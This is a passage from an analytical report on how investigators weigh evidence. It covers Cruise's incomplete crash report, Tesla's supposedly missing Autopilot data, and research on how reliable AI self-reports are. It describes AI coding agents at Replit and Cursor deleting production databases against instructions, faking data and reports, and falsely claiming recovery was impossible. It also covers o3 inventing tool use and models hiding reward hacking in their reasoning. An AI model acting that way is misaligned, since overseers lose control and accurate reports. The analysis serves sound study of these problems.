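Quinn Emanuel criticized the first report for what it left out. Such an omission can mislead readers. The order asked for post-crash details, so an official who found none in the report could reasonably infer that nothing important had happened after the impact. Some Cruise employees argued that the order covered only the collision itself. The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system disagreed, as did Quinn Emanuel, and the order's reference to post-crash details makes the narrower reading hard to support.

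NHTSA has since relaxed the order with its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days to report instead of one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a new $1,000 damage threshold that exempts some minor crashes. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) explains that a company also no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported. This reduces paperwork, but it can leave investigators without a second account to compare with the first.

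The order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes NHTSA's plan to replace it with a permanent rule. In a 2026 paperwork filing, NHTSA still based the reporting duty on the order as amended in 2025. A longer deadline would probably not have helped here, since more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the one-day report went in, and the 10-day report omitted it too. It might help a company that is still gathering facts.

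### Could the video speak for itself?

Cruise's staff defended their briefings by saying they had shown or offered the full video to every agency, intending to let it "speak for itself". This defence has some merit. At the 3:30 p.m. meeting, where the connection held, city officials noticed that the car had moved off with the woman underneath. So did Cruise employees there who had never seen the video, one of whom called the moment a "jolt of lightning". NHTSA also learned of the dragging from the video, according to the agency's statement in SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). Cruise had sent the agency the file about an hour before the first written report.

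But the dragging, though clear to some viewers of the video, was easy for others to miss, because the recording had no sound and showed it in one of nine panes. Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, watched the video with the mayor's adviser and says she saw the car move again but did not notice the dragging. Bleich, Cruise's chief lawyer, says he left the DMV briefing still unaware of it because he had been watching the officials' reactions instead of the screen. It is hard to blame the DMV for missing it too. Cruise employees recalled that some of the officials had their heads in their hands after seeing the woman hit.

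The timing also contradicts the defence. The file reached the DMV only on October 13 and the Public Utilities Commission only on October 19. Yet Cruise claimed in an October 24 blog post that, shortly after the incident, its team had proactively shared information, including the full video, with both agencies and NHTSA.

Accounts inside the company also became more favorable to Cruise over time. In late October an employee asked why the first report to NHTSA had omitted the movement. Rubenstein drafted a reply saying that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video at the morning meeting. Fenrick approved the reply, but Bleich did not use it. But on October 3 Rubenstein had written that the video cut out before the car moved again. The earlier message is better evidence because nobody had yet accused Cruise of hiding anything.

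Even if the video had played without problems, showing it would not have met the order's requirement for a written description. A written description shows what the company considers important and commits it to an account that others can check.

### Penalties, and the question of intent

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the danger to pedestrians and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which the DMV had learned about from another agency. The California Public Utilities Commission accused Cruise of withholding a full account for 15 days and of misleading the public in its blog post. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500, the maximum daily fine of $7,500 for each of the 15 days. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the commission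 rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million.

In a consent order announced in September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise. By then Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four with incomplete descriptions, so the San Francisco report was not the only one that left out details.

None of these penalties required proof that Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA and played it to city agencies on the same day, which makes little sense if Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

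That is a good argument against there having been a plan to conceal the dragging, but a much weaker one against the possibility that some employees realised the officials had missed it and were content not to tell them. Two interviewees gave second-hand accounts of a participant's relief that the DMV had not noticed, and one account included the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied that relief afterwards does not prove that anyone had intended to deceive. That is true, but Cruise then had ten days to correct the DMV's impression before it handed over the video.

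In November 2024, the Justice Department charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (Claims Journal, 2024). The three-year agreement deferred prosecution, so no jury heard the evidence.

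The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the charge concerned the written report, while Quinn Emanuel based its case for good faith mostly on the meetings and the video. Where they do conflict, Cruise's admission probably deserves more weight than a finding by lawyers whom Cruise and General Motors had hired. A company has good reason not to admit a crime, though it may accept a prosecutor's wording to avoid a trial. It is unclear how the intent arose, since Quinn Emanuel found that nobody had discussed including the dragging in the first report.

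## The Tesla crash in Key Largo, 2019: data said to be missing and then recovered

Cruise left the dragging out of its reports, but it never denied having the video. In a lawsuit over a crash in Florida, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the most important record of the crash, although the record was on Tesla's servers.

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction on Card Sound Road in Key Largo. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within the lane and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for the car. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

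### What the car stored and sent

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally packs its camera video and other data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Engineers can turn a snapshot into an "augmented video" that shows what the software detected and what it planned to do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car usually sends the file to Tesla wirelessly, and Tesla's system indexes it under the Autopilot computer's ID number. The system then unpacks the file and distributes the contents across its servers, where a second index lists them under a trip number.

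McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts and openly sides with the plaintiffs. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that Tesla's servers automatically acknowledged the file and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Witnesses testified that this was standard practice. Unlinking removes the entry that a computer uses to find a file, but the contents stay in memory until other data overwrites them. After that, Tesla had the only copy that anyone could open normally.

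### What Tesla told the police and the lawyers

In May 2019 Corporal David Riso, who was investigating the death for the Florida Highway Patrol, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer told him to send a letter instead and dictated its contents. Tesla responded with call logs and the owner's manual, but not the snapshot. Electrek concludes that the lawyer worded the letter to keep the snapshot out of Tesla's response. The letter had that effect, but Riso's testimony does not establish whether the lawyer knew Tesla had the snapshot.

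In June Riso took two of the car's computers, the media unit behind the centre screen and the Autopilot unit, to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that retrieving Autopilot data was outside his expertise, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025). He also swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. If he examined only the media unit, his remark was not evidence that the snapshot was corrupted. Switching on the Autopilot unit put the unlinked snapshot file at risk, because start-up can trigger software updates that write to the same memory.

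Benavides Leon's sister sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued it in 2022. In May 2023 their lawyers began asking for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla searched its servers and found forward-camera footage and some diagnostic logs, but neither the computer's ID nor the trip number appeared in its indexes. It concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already handed over.

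### Recovering the file

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs had consulted a hacker known online as greentheonly because he recovers data from wrecked Teslas, and he objected that switching on the unit could destroy the evidence.

The two sides agreed on terms for making a forensic copy. Electrek describes it as a bit-for-bit image of the memory chip, which includes areas that the computer treats as empty. Greentheonly opened the copy on his laptop in a Starbucks. Within minutes he found data marked for deletion and the car's record that Tesla had received the snapshot. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, also found the file's name, its location on Tesla's server and its cryptographic hash.

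Now that the plaintiffs knew exactly what to ask for, Electrek reports, they subpoenaed the logs of Tesla's cloud storage, and Tesla produced the file along with access logs showing that it had been there since 6:16 p.m. Pacific time on the day of the crash. That was 9:16 p.m. in Florida, two minutes after the time Thadani and Siddiqui give for the collision. Electrek dates these events to May 2025, but Tesla's admission that it had the data, at least, came before the judge's order of April 14.

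Tesla's software wrote both the car's record of the upload and the server logs. But the police had held the car's computer since June 2019, so Tesla had little opportunity to alter its data except during the service-centre visit. Both records also weakened Tesla's case, as Uber's log had weakened Uber's, so Tesla is unlikely to have invented them.

### How to weigh a search that finds nothing

Tesla's statement that the car had sent no snapshot was an inference. Its staff had observed only that two identifiers were missing from its indexes, which would also happen if the system had failed to index the file or somebody had removed the entries.

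An investigator should therefore ask how often the same search misses a file that exists. Tesla could have tested this by searching for snapshots it knew it had received from other crashes. It could also have checked a record that did not depend on the indexes, such as the log of incoming uploads.

The significance of a failed search also depends on how likely the record was to exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of cars in such crashes send Tesla a snapshot and that the search misses one stored file in ten. Before the search, the odds that Tesla has the file are 19 to 1. The search has a 10% chance of finding nothing if the file is there and a 100% chance if it is not, so finding nothing lowers the odds to 1.9 to 1. The file is still more likely than not to be on the servers. When a system normally creates a record, a failed search is a reason to look elsewhere before concluding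 that the record never existed.

The car was the obvious place to look for a second copy, and Tesla knew who might have it, since it told the plaintiffs that it understood the Highway Patrol had the computers. After a joint inspection in October 2024, Tesla produced only additional logs from the media unit. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole snapshot, using methods that Tesla called "unconventional and untested". Anyone who reports that a device contains no record should explain how they searched it, because an ordinary search will not find an unlinked file.

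### What the data added

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists the facts both sides agreed on before trial. The table combines some of these facts with the detections in the augmented video described by Thadani and Siddiqui and the plaintiffs' claim about the radar. The times for the three distances are approximate and assume a steady 62 mph.

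| Before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 66 seconds | A visual alert warns that cruise control will not brake, because McGee is overriding it |
| Over 350 feet (3.8 seconds or more) | Radar detects the stationary Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| 170 feet (1.9 seconds) | The software detects a vehicle |
| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot aborts with a visual alert; the car gives no cause |
| 116 feet (1.3 seconds) | The software detects a pedestrian |

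The car also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road. It gave no audible warning of any of these obstacles and never applied the emergency brakes, although both the collision warning and the emergency braking can work at up to 90 mph. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of falsely claiming that Autopilot was not engaged before the crash. By the time of the order, both sides accepted that it had been engaged to some degree. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode cruise control's 45 mph limit on such roads, but not hard enough to switch Autopilot off.

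The data largely confirmed McGee's own account. He had told the 911 operator that he dropped his phone and was looking down. He also told police that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up, but according to the court's summary he did not brake before the impact. Other records showed that Autopilot had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months, and that he often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. On the last drive he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

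The two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, never concluded firmly that the brakes should have engaged. According to Electrek, he found that the car's map marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, and that the system had stayed on anyway. The data could not show whether McGee would have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot. Moore and another of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that McGee might have been.

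Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith told jurors that the video helped the company because it showed that McGee had time to react. The distances in the video are poor evidence of that, since a car at 62 mph covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. McGee gave much better evidence when he acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. The plaintiffs used the same video to argue that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him.

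### Mistake or concealment?

Tesla maintained that it had searched diligently and made a reasonable mistake, or at worst a negligent one, in a situation it had never faced before. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". He also told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding data so helpful to it. That argument is weak because the plaintiffs found the data helpful too.

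The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had received and indexed the snapshot properly, and that someone later tried to delete it from the servers. They also accused the company of steering Riso away from the file and of trying to overwrite the copy in the car. One of their lawyers argued that so much had gone wrong that it must have been intentional.

That argument is weaker because the failures were not independent of one another. Once Tesla's staff wrongly believed that the car had sent nothing, they would have repeated the error in every later answer to the plaintiffs and the court. But this does not explain why the identifiers were missing, or the letter and the service-centre visit in 2019, years before the search that Tesla described. A software engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the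 central database. Such a deletion might have removed the index entries but left the unpacked files, which would fit both the failed search and the later discovery. The testimony is the strongest evidence for the plaintiffs' account, though it does not establish who deleted the copy or why.

Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the dispute on April 14, 2025, three months before the trial. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that the company had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She refused to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, a sanction that requires very strong proof of bad faith, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. In a different Florida case, a judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully disregarded two orders to produce documents, according to CleanTechnica (2025). That finding makes it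 harder to assume Tesla's good faith, but it is not evidence of what happened to McGee's snapshot.

### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down the award against Tesla into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Angulo's award is 33% of the $70 million at which the jury valued his losses.

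It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the evidence about its handling of the data a "sideshow" that had inflamed the jurors, and argued that Bloom had ultimately treated it as irrelevant to punitive damages. Tesla was not neutral, since it needed to show that the evidence had done harm to win a new trial. Two outside experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) put more weight on Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

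Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has asked the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

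## The Replit database deletion, and tests of what AI systems say about themselves

Tesla incorrectly told a court that it had no more crash data. Similarly, in July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a database and incorrectly told its user that the records could not be recovered, and the user almost gave up on getting them back. The agent also produced a confession, which the press quoted widely.

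The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was trying out an agent from Replit, whose customers build apps by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts and posted about his progress on X almost every day.

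### The deletion and the confession

According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on July 17, the eighth day, that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and had lied about a test. He had also told it to stop changing the code (a code freeze). The next day he posted that the agent had deleted the production (live) database.

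The agent did not confess in its first message, which is quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. It wrote that the database had worked when Lemkin last logged in but now appeared empty, and that something had "cleared the data" in between. In another message, the agent wrote that it had run a command, npm run db:push, without permission because it had panicked.

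Lemkin then questioned the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes, repeating his question almost word for word. It said the lost data covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and it called its conduct a catastrophic failure. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of what it had done out of 100, it answered 95.

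The agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) dates his post about this to July 19, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* dates it to July 18, possibly only because of time zones.

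Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20. He confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable. He said Replit would separate development databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. He also offered Lemkin a refund.

### Which of the agent's claims held up

| The agent's claim | Other evidence |
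|---|---|
| It deleted live data | Masad confirmed this |
| It did so by running npm run db:push | None in the press accounts; Replit's command log could settle it |
| The data covered 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies | Lemkin's company gives the same figures, but may have taken them from the agent |
| It broke explicit instructions | Lemkin agrees, but did not publish all his prompts |
| Rollback was impossible and every version was gone | False |
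| It destroyed months of work | Doubtful, since Lemkin had been building the app for nine days |
| It panicked | No record could confirm this |

Masad's confirmation is the best evidence for the deletion, because Replit could examine its own systems and the admission embarrassed the company. But his statement does not cover the details. The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Readers have only the screenshots he chose to post, and he had a grievance and a large audience. They can't tell, for example, whether the agent admitted the deletion before or after he accused it.

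The agent's stated motive has a gap. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted to panicking in response to empty queries, which are requests to the database that returned nothing. If the queries were empty because the data had already gone, the command that followed cannot have deleted it. If the data was still there, something else made the queries return nothing, and the agent's explanation doesn't include it. The command's name, db:push, doesn't resolve this. Developers commonly use that name for a script that changes a database's structure to match the code, which can delete data as a side effect, but each project defines its own scripts. An investigator would want the script, the time it ran and the contents of the database just before.

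The claim about months of work is probably an exaggeration, although the contact records could have taken longer to compile than the app took to build. The claim still appeared in 80 Level's headline.

Lemkin's company, SaaStr, concluded that the agent had tried to conceal the deletion. It also reports that he had given eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. The Register quotes him on the eleven warnings right after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created, so it is unclear which behaviour he had warned it against. His complaints about fake data began before the deletion, though the fake data is easily mistaken for part of a cover-up.

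The agent's first message could have been a deliberate evasion, or the agent may have found an empty database and not connected it with its own earlier command. To distinguish the two, an investigator would need to know whether the command was still in the text the model received when it wrote the message.

Ignorance explains the agent's false claim about rollback better than deceit does. Masad said that the agent had not had access to the right internal documentation. Replit announced in its changelog for August 1, 2025 that the agent could now consult the product's documentation directly (Replit, 2025), which fits his explanation. The correct information was available to Lemkin. According to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes, and Neon, whose technology underlies the feature, likewise describes each saved version as containing both code and data. But without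 the documentation, the agent had no grounds for declaring recovery impossible. It stated this guess as confidently as its account of the deletion, and Lemkin could not tell the two apart by their wording.

He told Fortune afterwards that he should have challenged what the agent told him. The false statement could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believes data is gone may stop looking for it or overwrite what remains.

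The quoted confession is also a poor guide to the cause, because it dwells on disobedience and panic and does not mention that Replit's design gave a test environment unrestricted access to live records. SaaStr explains that the app used a single database for testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. A Replit spokesperson quoted in The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) said that developers previously had to separate the two themselves. The code freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the software did not enforce it. On July 20 Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds.

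### A second confession, from 2026

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, published an account the next day that drew more than 6.8 million views. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane wrote that the deletion took about nine seconds.

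Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the answer. The agent quoted a rule against guessing and admitted breaking it. It wrote that it had assumed deleting a test volume would affect only the test environment, that it had not checked this, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the answer's tone to the obsequiousness of the underlying models.

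The evidence for the deletion is better than in the Replit case. A copy of Crane's post on Readwise includes the command, which names the volume to be deleted. Abdelwahab reproduces the same command for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the agent had used a token with full permissions to call an old interface that deleted data immediately, without the delay Railway applied elsewhere. Railway received the request on its own systems, so its account does not depend on the agent's report or Crane's screenshots.

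Most of this confession can be checked, too. A full transcript would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had looked up the volume before deleting it. It would not show whether the agent had assumed that the deletion would stay within the test environment, unless the agent had written this down before sending the command. The alleged assumption is still a more useful lead than "I panicked", because an engineer can test how far such a command reaches.

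In this case people were wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Crane reported that the backups had been deleted along with the volume, as Railway's documentation said they would be, and that his latest usable copy was three months old. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also first indicated that it could not recover the data. But Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. Cooper said that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. By then Crane had been without the data for more than a day, although he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes.

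### Where an agent's explanation comes from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text it has been given. When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, that text normally includes the question, the agent's instructions and as much of the earlier conversation as the software has kept. The model has also learned from a large amount of human writing, including many apologies and accounts of people panicking at work. It can combine this material into a plausible explanation even if the real cause appears nowhere in the text. Torsten Volk, an industry analyst quoted by TechTarget, said the model predicts what "sounds right".

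The explanation may still be correct. If the command is still in the conversation, the agent can read it and report it accurately, as a person reading it could. When a model rereads a transcript, it computes much the same internal states as it did the first time, so its explanation could in principle draw on them. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this. They can't do it for reasoning that the software has deleted.

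Chance also affects what a model says about itself. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time it is asked the same question. An investigator can therefore ask a question several times, each in a fresh copy of the conversation, and compare the answers. If they conflict, at least some are wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because the model may be repeating the same plausible mistake.

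The research group Transluce found an extreme case when it tested an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations in which o3 claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and described a program it claimed to have used to test it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model said it had miscopied the result from a terminal, which did not exist. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop.

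Transluce used automated questioners to look for more examples and found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other models. OpenAI's software removed the model's reasoning from the conversation after each turn, so when a user asked how the model had reached an answer, it had to reply without that reasoning. Transluce suggested this as one possible explanation for the false claims, but it can't explain all of them, because some appeared in the first answer. Before interviewing a model, an investigator can and should find out what it will be able to read.

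A model can give a false explanation of how it did a task even immediately after doing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal computation by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

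The model added the numbers correctly but gave a wrong explanation of how it did so. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned to add separately during training. Adding two small numbers is very different from an agent's decision to delete a database, and the researchers could trace only part of the model's computation. Still, the experiment is unusually clear evidence because it compares a self-report with a record of the process itself. Investigators of the Replit deletion had no such record to check the agent's claim that it "panicked".

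### Pressure in the question

Lemkin's question contained the answer he expected. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin also pressed the agent to admit fault and had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. Pressure like this makes a confession less reliable, whether it comes from a police suspect or from a model trained to please its users.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. After a model answered a factual question, they told it they didn't think the answer was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. That model is old, and later ones may be much less likely to do this, but the result shows that an admission under challenge can be nearly worthless as evidence.

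Investigators can use the likelihood ratio to compare ways of questioning an agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent accused of deleting a database admits it 95% of the time if it did it and 50% of the time if it did not. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which raises the probability that the agent did it from 50% to about 66%. If the investigator instead asks only what happened to the database, an agent that deleted it might say so 40% of the time, and one that did not might claim to have done so 2% of the time. The ratio is then 20, which raises the same 50% to about 95%. The open question produces fewer admissions, but each is much stronger evidence.

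### Reasoning written before the answer

A leading question can't distort a chain of thought that the model wrote before anyone questioned it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much such reasoning reveals. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Others looked improper, such as a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

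Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Further training on hard problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Sometimes they gave elaborate arguments for the wrong answer instead.

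If a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and never mentions one it did not use, then finding no mention has a likelihood ratio of 0.75. An investigator who started with a 50% probability that the model used the hint should lower it only to about 43%. The absence of a bad motive from a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of a good one, while a stated bad motive is strong evidence of a bad one, because models seldom have a reason to invent it.

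METR objected to a broader reading of such results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint gives a professor's answer, a model can adopt that answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. METR made the hints harder to use, so that a model needed several steps to get the answer from them. The models then almost always left signs of those steps in their reasoning.

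This is a substantial point in favour of transcripts. An agent that breaks into another company's network has to keep track of many steps, so much of its planning will probably appear in writing, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. But deleting a database takes one command, and the decision to send it could leave no trace in the reasoning. METR's result also concerns models that were not trying to hide anything, so an investigator needs to know whether training taught the model to hide its reasoning about misconduct.

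### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make models' self-reports more reliable by rewarding honesty separately. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to answer a request and then write a confession listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it had followed them. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession could reduce the reward for the original answer. This was meant to make honesty the easiest way to earn the reward for the confession.

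The team then tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating on a test or ignoring an instruction. On average, the model both broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it must have failed to confess to a larger share of its violations. If it had broken the rules in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

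The result is still encouraging and suggests that models can often identify their own violations when they have no incentive to hide them. The researchers had set up the tests, so they could check each confession against what the model had done. But a model can confess only what it recognises as a violation. OpenAI found that many of the missing confessions came from confusion about what the instructions required, and the Replit agent's false statement about rollback may have been a similar error. If the agent sincerely believed that recovery was impossible, it would not have known that there was a false statement to confess.

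The training also concerned whether the model had complied, which is easier to verify than why it acted. A grader can mark "I ran a command during the freeze" as true or false but has no such standard for "I panicked". Training on explanations of that kind might reward a convincing story as readily as a true one.

### Can a model detect its own internal states?

The strongest evidence that self-reports are more than plausible text comes from *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), which tested whether a model could detect changes to its internal state. Lindsey at Anthropic first identified the pattern of internal activity that accompanied a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

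Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were the most successful models. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best place and strength. In some runs it reported the thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. The models in commercial use seldom or never reported an injected thought when there was none. A report was therefore informative, but because the model missed most injections, the lack of a report was little evidence that nothing had been injected.

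A second experiment is closer to questioning an agent about its actions. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity at an earlier point, the model more often said the word was intentional and gave a reason for it. Its answer evidently drew on something about its earlier state, and the injection there misled it. The model therefore showed some introspection about its intention, although it made up the reason.

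The 20% figure does not apply to incident investigations, because Lindsey chose the concepts, injected them artificially and knew the right answer each time. An agent's reasons for deleting a database involve far more than a single concept, and no one has the correct answers to score its explanation against.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found some self-knowledge by another method in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it was using information about itself that the examples did not contain. It had this advantage in simple tasks but not in more complicated ones, which are the kind that incidents usually involve.

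### What a self-report is good for

One view is that investigators should treat an agent's account as generated text and give it almost no weight. In both the addition experiment and Transluce's conversations, models gave detailed, confident accounts of things they had not done, which supports this view, as does the Replit agent's statement about rollback. Its supporters can also argue that a published confession does harm because it gives the public the culprit it wants and diverts attention from a badly designed system. That is a fair criticism of much of the coverage of Replit and PocketOS.

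The other view is that a self-report is quick to get and often a useful lead. An agent can go through thousands of lines of its own transcript in seconds and point to a command that a person would take an hour to find. OpenAI's confession training supports this view most directly, because the admissions concerned conduct that the researchers could check. The introspection results support it more weakly, since they make it less plausible that models have no access to their own states but do not show that a model can explain an action.

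The second view is more convincing for admissions of specific acts, and the first for reasons and denials. If an admission names a command, a file or a time, the investigator can use it to find the relevant part of the log. If the log confirms the admission, the investigator can rely on the log instead. If the log contradicts it, little is lost except the time spent checking. There is usually no record to check a stated reason against, so it deserves some weight if the agent wrote the same reason before it acted, and very little otherwise.

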